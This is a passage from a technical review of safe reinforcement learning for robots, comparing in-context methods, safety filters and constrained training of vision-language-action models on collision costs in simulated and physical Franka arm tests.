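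The theorem doesn't show that training reaches a fixed point, and Moeini and colleagues leave convergence open. The theorem also describes updates that find the best policy for each λ, while the working algorithm takes gradient steps with learned critics. More seriously for safety, training can enforce the limit only on the training tasks. A policy that stays within the limit on those tasks could still exceed it in every episode of an unfamiliar one.

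### Tasks with hidden hazards

Moeini and colleagues built three groups of simulated tasks to test SCARED. In each, the agent must discover something that it can't observe directly.

| Tasks | What is hidden | What incurs cost | Test episodes | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | Goal and obstacles in a grid | Stepping on an obstacle | 50 | 1–10 |
| SafeDarkMujoco (Point, Car) | Goal and obstacles in an open arena | Touching an obstacle | 20 | 10–50 |
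| SafeVelocity (HalfCheetah, Ant) | Speed limit | Exceeding the speed limit | 20 | 0–5 |

In the first two groups, the test layouts differ systematically from the training layouts. The agent starts at the centre, and goals and obstacles tend to be near it in training and near the edges in testing. The probability of drawing a cell is proportional to e^(−αd) in training and e^(αd) in testing, where d is the cell's distance from the centre. The experiments use α = 0.5, so the centre of a 9 × 9 grid is about 17 times as likely to be drawn as a corner in training, and the ratio reverses in testing. Moeini and colleagues prove that the overlap between the two distributions approaches zero as α goes to infinity, but at 0.5 the distributions for a single cell still share about half of their probability. The third group is a milder test because its speed limits, though new, come from the training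 range.

SCARED's return rose and its cost fell in all five environments as the history grew, so the early episodes had the highest costs. The paper averages its cost-per-episode curves over 100 budgets, which makes it hard to tell whether the first episode met any particular budget. A second set of curves compares each budget with the highest cost of any episode, including the first. The highest cost stayed close to the budget, and Moeini and colleagues report that nearly all episodes were within it. These curves are averaged over tasks, though, so the highest cost on some tasks may have been well over budget.

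SCARED's standard network has a context of 1,500 steps, enough to hold a complete test of 50 episodes of 30 steps or 20 episodes of 75. It did worse in SafeDarkRoom when the context was only 150 steps. That holds five full-length episodes, so the agent can forget where it found an obstacle. The size of the network made little difference.

Pretraining for SafeDarkRoom took about a million simulated steps. Each episode lasted at most 30 steps, so the agent trained on at least 33,000 episodes and was free to hit obstacles in all of them.

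### Checking actions against the remaining budget

SCARED learns caution during pretraining, but nothing in deployment stops it from choosing an action that is likely to exceed the remaining budget. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add a safety filter for this purpose. An encoder network condenses the history and current state into a short list of numbers. From these, four cost critics estimate the future cost of each candidate action, and the filter uses the highest estimate, Q_c⁺. It then chooses among the actions with weights

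w(a) = π(a | s, H) · exp(−max(0, Q_c⁺(a) − B))

where B is the remaining budget. Suppose B is 3 and the policy considers two actions equally good, with estimated costs of 2 and 5. The cheaper action keeps its full weight, while the other keeps e^(−2), or 14%. The filter therefore picks the cheaper one 88% of the time. When actions are continuous, it draws eight candidates from the policy and weights them by the exponential alone. If all eight are dangerous, it has no safe action to choose.

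CAPS makes a similar check, but Q-Barrier's critics also take earlier episodes as input, so their estimate for the same movement can rise after the agent has hit something nearby.

The published settings multiply the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, which makes the check more lenient. With a factor of 1.5, the budget in the example becomes 4.5, and the filter picks the lower-cost action only 62% of the time. A stricter version removes every candidate over the budget and, if none remain, picks the candidate with the lowest estimated cost. The two versions performed similarly on most tasks. On HalfCheetah, the strict version had a higher return but a higher cost, possibly because errors in the learned model pushed actions across the threshold.

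The formal constraint is also looser than SCARED's, because it limits only the average cost over all episodes. The sequence of 9, 4 and 2 meets a limit of 5, so an agent can make up for a dangerous first episode by being careful later.

Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on how far one episode can exceed its budget. If at least one candidate action appears to fit the budget at the start, the excess is at most the sum of three errors over all steps: how much the chosen action's estimated cost exceeds the lowest estimate among the candidates, how much the critic underestimates cost from one step to the next, and the effect of errors in predicting the next state. If these errors total 0.1 per step, the bound allows an excess of 3 over a 30-step episode. On test tasks, the critic passed a closely related check on only 70% to 90% of steps, so they don't claim that the bound certifies the whole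 system as safe.

The next table gives mean costs per episode.

| Task | SCARED | Q-Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.84 | 0.35 |
| Point, from episode 3 | 4.00 | 2.99 |
| Car, from episode 2 | 2.95 | 2.37 |

Q-Barrier also raised the mean return from 0.62 to 0.90 in SafeDarkRoom and from 248 to 324 in Ant. It lowered the return from 253 to 154 in HalfCheetah, so the agent there was safer partly because it did less.

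Q-Barrier had higher costs than SCARED in the first two episodes in Point and the first episode in Car. The reductions of 25% in Point and 20% in Car cover only the later episodes. In tests over a range of budgets, which average the cost over every episode, Q-Barrier's cost was only 2.1% lower in Point and 1.0% lower in Car. If the two sets of results are comparable and each test lasted 20 episodes, Q-Barrier's total cost was about 16 higher than SCARED's over the first two episodes in Point and about 10 higher in the first episode in Car.

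The higher early cost came with higher return, so the agent was probably exploring more. The critics can't predict where the hidden obstacles are until the agent has touched some, and budgets of 10 to 50 allow many collisions before the filter intervenes. The filter may not be the only cause. Q-Barrier's training includes extra objectives that change the shared encoder, so its policy can differ from SCARED's even before filtering.

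In SafeDarkRoom, where each goal reached earns one point, Q-Barrier earned a total return of more than 40 with a budget near 1, while SCARED earned less than 10. Q-Barrier's average cost stayed within most of the budgets tested. The violations occurred at budgets near zero, where even a small error in the critics can put the agent over budget. Some safety rules, such as one that a robot must never touch anything, set the budget at exactly zero.

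### Returning to static data

Moeini and colleagues also tested a baseline for SCARED called safe algorithm distillation. They trained a transformer on the learning histories of PPO-Lagrangian, a standard online algorithm that uses a Lagrange multiplier, and gave it a requested return and cost. The baseline adapted in SafeDarkRoom, but more slowly than SCARED. In Point and Car its cost did not fall as its history grew, and in Ant its cost rose while its return fell.

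Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, try to improve this offline approach. They argue that the histories of a safe learning algorithm show a policy getting better, but don't show how to search for a hidden goal without using much of the budget, or how to behave when little of it remains. They therefore replace the learning algorithm with a hand-designed teacher that receives only the information the trained network will have. The teacher searches until it finds the goal or speed limit, then uses the best available behaviour that fits the budget.

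In the grid, the teacher tries a new move with probability

0.1 + 0.9 · B / 15

and otherwise waits. With the largest budget of 15 it always tries one, with 5 left it does so 40% of the time, and with nothing left 10% of the time. It never repeats a move that incurred a cost. But it must try a move after two waits in a row, so it goes on exploring even with no budget left.

The training data mixed histories from a strong and a weak version of the teacher. The strong one exceeded its budget in 5% to 13% of episodes, depending on the task, and the weak one in 5% to 33%. The network learned to imitate both, including their violations.

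Varying the teacher's budget helped most in the grid. Compared with data in which every episode started with the largest budget, it raised the final return by 0.17 and reduced the share of episodes over budget by 8.5 percentage points. When every episode starts with the largest budget, small remaining budgets appear in the data only after a run of collisions, so the network gets little training on starting with one. On the other tasks, varied budgets usually raised the return, but costs sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

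The network learns from static data, but few robot owners would have data like this. The grid task alone used 309 simulated training tasks and nearly 30 million steps. The teacher also requires a separate search strategy and expert for each kind of task, and on the robots it relies on controllers trained for 6 to 30 million steps.

### A multiplier that adjusts during deployment

Kwon and colleagues also propose A-Lag, which applies a Lagrange multiplier during deployment instead of training. An extra output of the network estimates the immediate cost ĉ of each action, and the policy becomes

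π_λ(a | s, H) ∝ π(a | s, H) · exp(−λ · ĉ(a))

The multiplier starts at zero. After each episode it changes to

λ + η · (C_k − c) / c_max

but must stay between 0 and λ_max. Here c_max is the largest budget for the task. In the grid, c_max is 15, and η and λ_max are both 1. If the limit is 5 and the first episode costs 11, λ rises to 0.4. An action whose estimated cost is 2 units higher than another's then loses 55% of its relative weight. The network's own weights don't change.

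λ also works as a simple long-term memory. For HalfCheetah and Ant, the network reads only the last 400 steps, or two full episodes, but λ still reflects the cost of earlier ones. The weakness is that ĉ covers only the next step. A robot sliding towards an obstacle incurs no cost until it makes contact, and by then a different action may not help.

The comparison used the same five kinds of task on a larger 13 × 13 grid with 50 obstacles. Each pair in the table lists safe algorithm distillation first and A-Lag second, both trained on the new teacher's data. Return is averaged over the last three episodes, and the other two measures cover all episodes.

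| Task | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 0.89 → 0.83 | 3.85 → 3.45 | 22.9% → 18.0% |
| Point | 0.17 → 0.16 | 10.04 → 9.69 | 13.9% → 13.7% |
| Car | 0.49 → 0.46 | 14.77 → 11.80 | 20.7% → 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 207 → 219 | 3.70 → 3.59 | 12.3% → 15.8% |
| Ant | 351 → 286 | 5.55 → 4.08 | 35.6% → 18.4% |

The last column is the most informative about safety. The grid budgets averaged 8, more than twice A-Lag's mean cost of 3.45, yet 18% of episodes went over budget. The published results for SCARED and Q-Barrier are mostly averages, so these methods may also have gone over budget more often than it appears.

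The multiplier accounts for only part of the difference between the two methods. When Kwon and colleagues held λ at zero, the A-Lag network exceeded its budget in 21.0% of Ant episodes, compared with 35.6% for the other network, although both had learned to imitate the same data with the same objective. Chance differences between training runs can explain that gap, since each method had only three random seeds. Compared with the same network at λ = 0, the multiplier reduced the share of episodes over budget on all five tasks, by 0.2 to 3.7 percentage points. In Ant, though, violations became more severe, with the average excess rising from 1.56 to 2.23.

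A-Lag's advantage over plain distillation also depends on the data. It had the lower mean cost in 16 of a further 25 combinations of task and teacher quality. With only the weak teacher's histories, its mean cost in Ant was 19, three times that of plain distillation.

Kwon and colleagues left SCARED and Q-Barrier out of these tests because both pretrain online. The tests therefore don't measure how much safety or return an agent loses by learning from static data.

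### Compared with methods that update weights

Moeini and colleagues compared SCARED with two methods that adjust their weights on each new task: MAML with a cost penalty, and Xu and Zhu's SafeMeta. MAML neither performed well nor adapted safely. SafeMeta had good returns in the two speed-limit tasks, but its violations did not decrease over the episodes. It also did not respond to changes in the budget. In the Q-Barrier tests on HalfCheetah, SafeMeta had higher returns than Q-Barrier, but its average cost was about 6 with a budget of 1.

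SafeMeta looks better in the distillation paper. Its return in the speed-limit tasks stayed near 210 at a mean cost of about 2.5, while A-Lag earned 219 in HalfCheetah at a cost of 3.6. The two results come from different test protocols, so small differences mean little. But SafeMeta's first episode was about as safe as its last, whereas A-Lag's cost was much higher in the first episode than in the second. For a robot that will get only a few trials, a steady policy might do less harm overall than one that starts with a high cost and then improves.

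Moeini and colleagues conclude that updating weights is not enough for safe exploration without a record of past episodes. This is plausible when the obstacles are invisible, because an agent that sees only its own position has to remember where it collided, and a few small weight updates are a poor way to store those locations. Both baselines also capped each update at a KL divergence of 0.001, which allows only a very small change in behaviour.

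Those settings limit the conclusion, because a method that made larger updates might have done better. The comparison also omits MESA, whose meta-learned safety critic checks actions while the agent learns. The relative network sizes are unclear too, because the paper describes the baselines' 205,510 parameters as comparable to SCARED's but elsewhere says that SCARED has about 6 million.

### When the history is empty

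At the start of the first episode, the agent has no history to use, so its safety depends entirely on its pretraining and its budget. Pretraining could be misleading in the tests with shifted layouts. Obstacles were mostly near the centre in training but mostly near the edges in these tests, so a network that had learned the training pattern would predict that the edges were relatively clear.

An agent can't explore these tasks without incurring some cost, because it can locate an obstacle only by touching it. In Moeini and colleagues' version of SafeDarkRoom, obstacles occupy 25 of the 81 cells. If they were spread evenly, each new cell would add an average cost of 0.31. A budget of 1 would allow about three new cells, and a budget of 10 about 32. Under the smaller budget, the agent hardly moves in a safe first episode, so it learns very little.

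A robot with a working camera would see most obstacles before touching them, so its first episode could be safer. But the robot might not survive the kind of collisions that the simulated agents learn from.

A-Lag offers no extra protection in the first episode because λ starts at zero. Its violation rate and average excess cost dropped after the first episode on every task. One remedy would be to start with a positive λ. Kwon and colleagues tried constant multipliers, which take effect from the first step. More episodes went over budget than with the adaptive version on three tasks, the same share did in Point, and slightly fewer did in Ant (17.4% against 18.4%). However, they chose constants that would not clearly reduce the return, and most were small. A large initial λ that falls as evidence accumulates would be more cautious.

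SCARED and Q-Barrier allow a simpler precaution, since both take the remaining budget as an input. An operator could set a budget of 1 for the first episode and raise it to 10 once the agent had found a clear route. However, both papers define the problem with the same budget in every episode, so changing it would give the networks histories unlike those in their training.

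## Simulation experiments with large vision-language-action models

SCARED's network has about six million weights, while a vision-language-action model can have seven billion. Before it controls a robot, such a model has already learned from web data what objects like mugs and stoves look like. That knowledge may help in a new scene, but it doesn't include how much contact is acceptable.

Developers usually train a VLA in stages, as Li, Yin and colleagues explain in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). They first train an image encoder and a language model on pictures and text from the web, then fine-tune the combined model on robot demonstrations. One common collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. Fine-tuning minimises the average over demonstrations of

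−Σ log π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t, l)

where l is the instruction and o_1 to o_t are the observations so far. The loss is low if the model gives a high probability to what the demonstrator did. It contains no cost and no cost limit. Suppose the demonstrator moves the gripper one centimetre above a glass. A copy that passes a centimetre too high and one that passes a centimetre too low have about the same loss, but the second may hit the glass.

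A vision-language-action model (VLA) can still cause many collisions after fine-tuning on only safe demonstrations. Several teams have tested VLAs on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a Franka arm that Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *VLSA*. Level I places an obstacle near the object to be picked up, and Level II places one in the path of the movement. *SafeDojo* (2026) fine-tuned a VLA on collision-free demonstrations from Level I, but the arm still touched an obstacle in 36% of test episodes, averaged over that level's 16 tasks.

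Researchers have tried two remedies: retraining the model under a constraint, or leaving it unchanged and correcting its actions.

### Retraining with a critic for danger

SafeVLA (Borong Zhang et al., 2025) uses Lagrangian relaxation to train a VLA in simulation. Its benchmark, Safety-CHORES, puts a wheeled robot with an arm in simulated homes that have tight corners, fragile objects and dangerous equipment.

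*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) compared SafeVLA with fine-tuning for reward alone. SafeVLA lowered the average cost per episode from 13.2 to 1.82 when the robot only had to navigate, and from 14.1 to 8.98 when it also had to fetch an object. However, the robot finished the task without any violation in only 59% of the navigation episodes and 34% of the fetching episodes with SafeVLA.

Their own method, ShieldVLA, trains a critic to estimate whether the robot can still avoid every future violation:

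Q(o, a) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(o) + γ · min(ℓ(o), Q(o′, a′))

The safety margin ℓ(o) is positive if the current camera view o looks safe and negative if it shows a violation. This is PROCO's formula with the sign reversed. If the critic's value Q is above a small threshold, the policy trains on reward and ignores cost. Otherwise it ignores reward and moves towards actions with a higher Q. A robot in an open hallway therefore learns to reach its goal quickly, and one rolling towards a vase learns only to avoid it.

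The method still has a form of multiplier, a weight β that sets how strongly the policy learns to recover and rises while the average cost is over a budget. Unlike λ, β has no effect in situations that the critic rates as safe.

The margin ℓ(o) comes from another vision-language model, which scores each camera frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room remains to manoeuvre. A simple regression calibrates the scores against one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened, so individual frames don't need labels.

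| Simulated environment | SafeVLA (success / cost) | ShieldVLA (success / cost) | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car seen from above | 0.22 / 2.66 | 0.32 / 1.30 | 1–2 million |
| Small wheeled robot | 0.34 / 14.6 | 0.54 / 6.90 | 12 million |
| Home navigation | 0.59 / 1.82 | 0.68 / 1.44 | 15 million |
| Home fetching | 0.34 / 8.98 | 0.49 / 5.50 | 25 million |
| Franka arm reaching | 0.34 / 13.4 | 0.45 / 3.50 | 15 million |

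Tayal and Nambi report an average gain of 0.13 in success rate and a 57% lower cumulative cost. The success figure matches the table, but the cost figure doesn't quite, since the five reductions average 47% and the summed costs fall by 55%. ShieldVLA also exceeded its cost budget in two environments, with 6.90 against a budget of 3 for the wheeled robot and 3.50 against 2 for the Franka arm. The wheeled robot's excess may be partly due to test episodes that could run four times as long as training episodes.

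A further test replaced the gate with an ordinary penalty based on the same critic. The wheeled robot's cost was then 7.80 and its success rate 0.33. Most of the reduction in cost from SafeVLA's 14.6 therefore did not require the gate, but nearly all of the gain in success did.

The frame labels are surprisingly weak. For frames just before contact, the scoring model ranked an unsafe frame as more dangerous than a safe one at best 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A smaller scoring model reached only 50% to 55%, yet the policy trained on its labels did almost as well, with a success rate of 0.56 and a cost of 7.59. Either these percentages don't measure what makes the labels useful, or the policy doesn't depend much on the labels.

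None of this training is few-shot. Fetching episodes last at most 600 steps, so 25 million steps means more than 40,000 episodes, and the robot could cause accidents in all of them. Like PROCO, ShieldVLA needs examples of unsafe events, and Tayal and Nambi name this as a limitation where such events are rare.

The test scenes were only partly new. The homes contained tasks held out from training, and further tests changed colours and lighting without retraining. With both changed, the wheeled robot's cost rose from 6.9 to 10.7 under ShieldVLA and from 14.6 to 22.7 under SafeVLA. In home navigation, ShieldVLA's cost fell. Tayal and Nambi suggest that the critic becomes more conservative in unfamiliar scenes and triggers recovery sooner. But they also describe the finished policy as running without the critic, which makes that explanation hard to accept.

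### Practising inside a video model

SafeDojo moves the practice out of the simulator. It fine-tunes a video generator with 14 billion parameters to predict the next eight camera frames from the current view and the next eight actions. The VLA practises in these generated videos, and a collision there damages nothing. (FOSP, the method for the Franka arm in the first section, also uses a learned world model, but not with a VLA.)

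For each starting scene, the VLA generates 16 imagined attempts. One network judges from the frames whether the task is succeeding, and another estimates the probability of contact at every step. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so that a brief collision doesn't disappear in a long, harmless movement. SafeDojo then scores each attempt against the others in its group:

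A = A_r − η · A_c

A_r and A_c measure how far the attempt's reward and cost are above the group average, in standard deviations. The multiplier η follows the usual dual update, with a limit of 0.2 on the predicted cost.

*SafeDojo* used 1,500 simulated trajectories for each group of four tasks, half of them with a collision, and then trained the VLA without collecting any more. By comparison, the paper reports 4,282 unsafe trajectories for one SafeVLA model trained on one of these groups. SafeDojo is therefore much closer to strictly offline learning, though 750 collisions would still be a lot for a physical robot.

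| Model | Level I: completed safely | Level I: collisions | Level II: completed safely | Level II: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 39% | 36% | 43% | 29% |
| SafeVLA | 45% | 29% | 50% | 24% |
| SafeDojo | 53% | 27% | 50% | 26% |

The collision figures are averages of the published per-task results. On Level I, SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA came mainly from finishing more tasks, since the two collided about equally often. All three models trained only on Level I, so Level II tests them on new obstacle positions. SafeDojo completed 49.62% of Level II episodes safely and SafeVLA 49.50%, a difference of one episode in 800 at the benchmark's usual 50 episodes per task.

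The starting value of η mattered a great deal because training used only 20 to 100 policy updates. On one task, the rate of safe completion was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. η changes too slowly to correct a bad starting value in so few updates. If the predicted cost is 0.4, for example, it rises by 0.01 per update, or 0.2 in 20 updates. Marvel's multiplier had the same problem, and in both cases the researchers found a good starting value by trying several in the simulator. The selected model's predicted cost was 0.1, half the limit, but *SafeDojo* acknowledges that this doesn't show that the deployed policy meets the original constraint.

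### Correcting the actions of an unchanged model

Hu and colleagues add a safety filter called AEGIS to a finished VLA. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the obstacle most likely to be in the way. An object detector and depth cameras locate it, and the filter fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around it. A second ellipsoid surrounds the gripper. With h as the gap between the two, the filter picks the action closest to the VLA's proposal that satisfies

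dh/dt ≥ −10 · h

This is a control barrier function, a rule that limits how fast a system may approach danger. At a gap of ten centimetres, the gripper may approach at up to one metre per second. At one centimetre the limit is ten centimetres per second, and at zero the gripper can't move any closer.

The filter needs no training or trials. Hu and colleagues prove that a gripper that starts clear of the obstacle never touches it, provided each ellipsoid fully encloses its object. They tested the filter on π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, in 1,600 SafeLIBERO episodes. It raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17% to 69% and the share of completed tasks from 58% to 68%. The other 31% of episodes had collisions that the proof doesn't rule out. In some, the filter chose the wrong obstacle or underestimated its size, and in others a part of the arm other than the gripper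 hit something.

AEGIS also assumes that obstacles don't move. Naming the obstacle takes too long to repeat at every step, so Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, get the same information faster from a single attention head in π0.5 that concentrates on whichever object the arm is about to approach. Their filter treats that object as the target and everything else as an obstacle, and updates all the positions 20 times a second. If the target is unclear, it treats every object as an obstacle.

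They added a third level to SafeLIBERO in which an obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds. Their comparison filter imitates AEGIS but receives the obstacle's true position from the simulator at the start of each episode. Each pair gives the share of episodes with a collision and the share completed safely, averaged over the four task groups.

| Obstacle | No filter | Located once | Attention-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
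| Near the target | 88% / 12% | 18% / 63% | 24% / 60% |
| In the path | 77% / 20% | 24% / 56% | 31% / 54% |
| Moving | 76% / 21% | 71% / 26% | 27% / 56% |

The attention-guided filter was slightly worse with fixed obstacles but far better with moving ones, where it reduced the collision rate by about 44 percentage points. Park and colleagues use a relaxed version of the barrier condition, which they say doesn't formally certify safety. Their filter protects only the gripper.

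VLA-Stem, from October 2026, replaces the fixed rule with a small learned policy. Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Stem*, argue that a filter corrects one action without regard to the rest of the planned movement. If the arm waits for an obstacle to pass, the VLA's next few actions no longer fit its position. VLA-Stem therefore treats the VLA's short plan as a path in space without a timetable. The small policy receives this path, the arm's joint positions and the location of nearby obstacles, and chooses every action itself. Its reward includes

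exp(−k · d)

where d is the distance to the nearest part of the path ahead and k sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. The arm can wait or make a detour and then continue from where it left off.

Zou and colleagues tested three simulated tasks, each with fixed and with moving obstacles. VLA-Stem completed 53% of episodes without a collision, compared with 24% for the VLSA filter. The difference in collisions was much smaller, with collisions in 21% of episodes for VLA-Stem and 29% for the filter. Without obstacles, VLA-Stem did at least as well as the VLA alone. VLA-Stem leaves the VLA unchanged but, unlike the two filters, it requires training, because its small policy first has to learn by trial and error in simulation.

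### A limit on the average or a check at every step

Hu and colleagues object that constrained training treats safety as one more objective to trade against reward, so the robot's safety in an unfamiliar scene depends on how well the network generalises. In a related criticism of SafeVLA, Tayal and Nambi argue that a limit on average total cost does not indicate whether the robot can still get out of its current situation, and that a penalty applied everywhere can make it too cautious where there is no danger.

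*SafeDojo* keeps the limit on average cost and argues that barrier filters need exact shapes and calibrated cameras, which robots in ordinary surroundings won't have. In its tests, the arm completed only 32% of Level I tasks with the AEGIS filter, compared with 52% for the same model without it. But Hu and colleagues had found that the filter raised completion by ten points.

The difference may come from the underlying models. Without a filter, π0.5 collided in 83% of episodes in Hu and colleagues' tests, often knocking over something that then blocked the task, so preventing collisions helped it finish. The model in *SafeDojo* had already been trained on collision-free demonstrations, so there were fewer collisions to prevent, while the corrections could still push the arm into positions missing from its training data. Hu and colleagues also observed this effect and recommend training on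 data that cover such positions. They attribute the remaining collisions to perception rather than the control rule, which is a fair defence of the theorem, but a robot needs both perception and control to work.

On collisions alone, the filter did better than any retrained model in the *SafeDojo* tests, with contact in 18.5% of Level I episodes and 11.5% of Level II episodes. Tayal and Nambi found something similar with another barrier filter, which had a lower average cost than SafeVLA in all five environments but a lower success rate in four. The usual headline measure does not show this advantage because it counts only tasks completed safely. An arm that stops short of somebody's hand and leaves the task unfinished scores zero, the same as an arm that hits the hand.

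For a robot near people, the collision rate should matter more, which favours a check at every step. But the evidence doesn't support relying on either approach alone, and proponents of the two approaches partly agree. *SafeDojo* recommends runtime monitoring and human oversight in addition to its own training.

### New scenes, but no trials in them

Many of these tests use scenes that differ from the training data. SafeDojo and SafeVLA were tested with new obstacle positions on Level II, and ShieldVLA with new colours and lighting. The filter experiments added obstacles to the tasks that π0.5 had learned.

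All of these simulated tests measure zero-shot transfer. The developers train the system, fix its weights and then test it in the new scene, so the robot doesn't learn from even a few episodes there. In the notation of the first section, only π₀ runs in M′. This avoids the risk of a bad update, but the robot can't learn from its mistakes. For example, if a filter's cameras miss a transparent glass in the first episode, they will probably keep missing it in later ones.

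A direct test of few-shot safe adaptation would be to fine-tune a VLA in the new scene under a cost limit, using ten or twenty episodes, and count the violations during training. Marvel came closer to that number of episodes, with 60, but it used small networks and did not change the environment.

### The physical trials

ShieldVLA and the attention-guided filter have results only from simulation. Hu and colleagues ran their filter on a real Franka arm in two tasks, each with two obstacle arrangements, and report that it avoided obstacles that the unfiltered model hit. They show this on video and give no success rates. Zou and colleagues report fewer collisions on a physical robot with fixed and moving obstacles, using a small policy trained entirely in simulation.

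*SafeDojo* gives counts for five tasks on Franka arms, with a box in the way and ten trials per task for each method.

| Method | Tasks completed | Completed without contact |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 10 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| AEGIS | 9 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| SafeVLA | 20 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| SafeDojo | 38 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

Ten trials are too few to compare the methods on any one task, but chance alone would rarely produce a total of 35 against 18. To adapt to the real arms, the researchers added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task to the simulated data and recorded no real accidents. Of these methods, this comes closest to safe adaptation from little data, because people supplied the new experience and the robot didn't have to explore. However, each task still requires 50 demonstrations from someone who can already perform it safely.

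## Trials on physical robots

Unlike the SafeDojo robots, the Franka arm that Cao and colleagues used to test their method, FOSP, had to explore. It ran its pretrained policy among unfamiliar obstacles, and training continued after each run. This experiment comes closest to testing the whole problem, because the policy learned from logs, the environment changed, the trials were few, and the researchers counted collisions before, during and after fine-tuning.

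### Learning inside a world model

FOSP first trains a world model on the logs. The model compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, then predicts the next state, reward and safety cost that follow an action. From any logged moment, it can simulate the next 15 steps under the current policy. The policy and critics train on these simulated steps, so each physical run yields much more training data than its 80 time steps.

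Cao and colleagues showed in simulation that the accuracy of the imagined costs depends on what behaviour the logs contain. When trained only on safe logs, the model predicted no costs, and the policy earned high rewards while ignoring hazards. With only unsafe logs, the model predicted danger so widely that the policy could no longer do the task. FOSP therefore needs examples of accidents, as PROCO does. Their standard dataset is one third safe, one third unsafe and one third random behaviour.

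It also trains a reachability estimate u(s), the probability that the current policy will violate a constraint at some point after state s. The training target is

max(v, γ_u · u(s′))

where v is 1 if s itself is a violation and 0 otherwise. With the published γ_u of 0.99, a collision that is certain in 20 steps gives an estimate of 0.82. The discount of 0.8 used with Recovery RL would give 0.01, so FOSP's estimate looks much further ahead.

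The estimate sets the balance between reward and cost. During offline training, the policy imitates each logged action with a weight of

(1 − u) · exp(β · A_r) + u · exp(−β · A_c)

A_r and A_c are the action's advantages in reward and cost, and β is 10. Suppose a bold action has advantages of 0.1 in both, and a cautious one has −0.1 in both. When u is 0.1, the bold action gets about four times the weight of the cautious one. When u is 0.9, the cautious action gets about four times the weight of the bold one. A further penalty pushes the estimated future cost towards zero.

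### Two policies sharing control

Before the robot acts in the new environment, FOSP freezes the old policy and adds a new one that continues to learn. This is the policy expansion described earlier, with cost added. Each policy proposes an action, and the probability of choosing action a is proportional to

exp( (Q(s, a) / Q_max − Q_c(s, a) / C_max) / α )

Q_max and C_max are the largest possible total reward and total cost. The old policy is meant to prevent the usual drop in performance when fine-tuning begins. In simulation, the transition was less stable without it.

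For the arm, the expression inside the inner brackets lies between −1 and 1. If the program divides it by the published α of 10, the best possible action is chosen over the worst only 55% of the time. If the program multiplies by 10 instead, a gap of 0.2 is enough for the better action to be chosen 88% of the time. The published settings don't show which is correct.

The critics can only choose between the old policy's proposal and the new policy's proposal. If the old policy is unsafe in the new environment and the new policy has hardly learned anything, both proposals may lead to a collision.

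### Results in simulation

The main simulated tests used five navigation tasks in which a robot sees the scene through a camera. For each task, FOSP trained on 600 logged episodes and then fine-tuned for 500,000 steps in the same environment. The table averages the published results over the five tasks, before and after fine-tuning. SafeDreamer is a similar method based on a Lagrange multiplier, and DreamerV3 ignores cost.

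| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FOSP | 11.1 → 16.2 | 7.6 → 0.5 |
| SafeDreamer | 6.7 → 12.5 | 7.8 → 1.0 |
| Recovery RL | 3.3 → 6.9 | 18.1 → 0.9 |
| DreamerV3 | 12.2 → 20.8 | 176 → 169 |

FOSP outperforms SafeDreamer mainly in reward. Its lower average cost comes from a single task with moving obstacles, where its final cost was 2.1 and SafeDreamer's was 4.5. On the other four tasks, both finished at 0.3 or less.

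Half a million steps is about 500 episodes at the benchmark's usual length of 1,000 steps, so these are not few-shot results. Cao and colleagues also reported results from earlier in fine-tuning. After 20,000 steps, or roughly 20 episodes, cost had fallen in four of the five tasks, in one case from 18.1 to 1.2. In the fifth it had risen from 1.5 to 3.4, and it was still 2.7 after 50,000 steps. Fine-tuning can therefore make a robot less safe at first, even in a familiar environment.

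Cao and colleagues also moved a pretrained agent to a version of its task with more hazards, including new kinds. Its safety cost started slightly higher than in the original environment and soon fell. The agent did much worse in a scene with the same task but entirely different visuals, because it couldn't recognise the hazards or the goal. They expect the arm to fail in a similar way if someone swapped the colours of its targets and obstacles.

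### The Franka arm on new layouts

The arm worked in a square 25 centimetres wide, filmed by one fixed camera. The 200 logged movements used three target positions and six obstacle positions. After half a million steps of offline training, the arm was tested on three new layouts. Cao and colleagues report 20 tests per layout at each stage. The table shows each measure before, during and after fine-tuning.

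| Layout | Tests with a collision | Tests that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 40% → 20% | 40% → 45% → 65% |
| 2 | 50% → 45% → 30% | 30% → 35% → 60% |
| 3 | 60% → 40% → 20% | 20% → 40% → 50% |

Across all three layouts, collisions fell from 32 in 60 tests to 14 in 60. Chance alone would produce a fall that large only about once in a thousand experiments, so the fine-tuning probably helped. The training was also short, which makes this the most encouraging result in the field for a robot that starts with only logged data. However, a person judged every success and collision, and the paper doesn't mention blinding.

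The results are much weaker as evidence of safe exploration. The arm still hit something in 25 of 60 tests during fine-tuning, compared with 32 before it, a difference that chance could easily explain. One likely reason for the collisions is that the frozen policy shared control and had collided in at least half of its own tests on these layouts. The reachability estimate had also learned from only 50 logged collisions, all in other obstacle layouts.

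The paper does not state outright how many trials this took. The results table gives 40 gradient steps, while the appendix refers to fine-tuning "over 40 trials" and to 40 fine-tuning iterations. Since the arm's model was updated after each trajectory, the arm most likely ran 40 trajectories per layout, or 3,200 time steps, with one gradient step after each trajectory. If so, and if the collision rates during fine-tuning apply to those trajectories, the arm had 16 to 18 collisions per layout while it learned.

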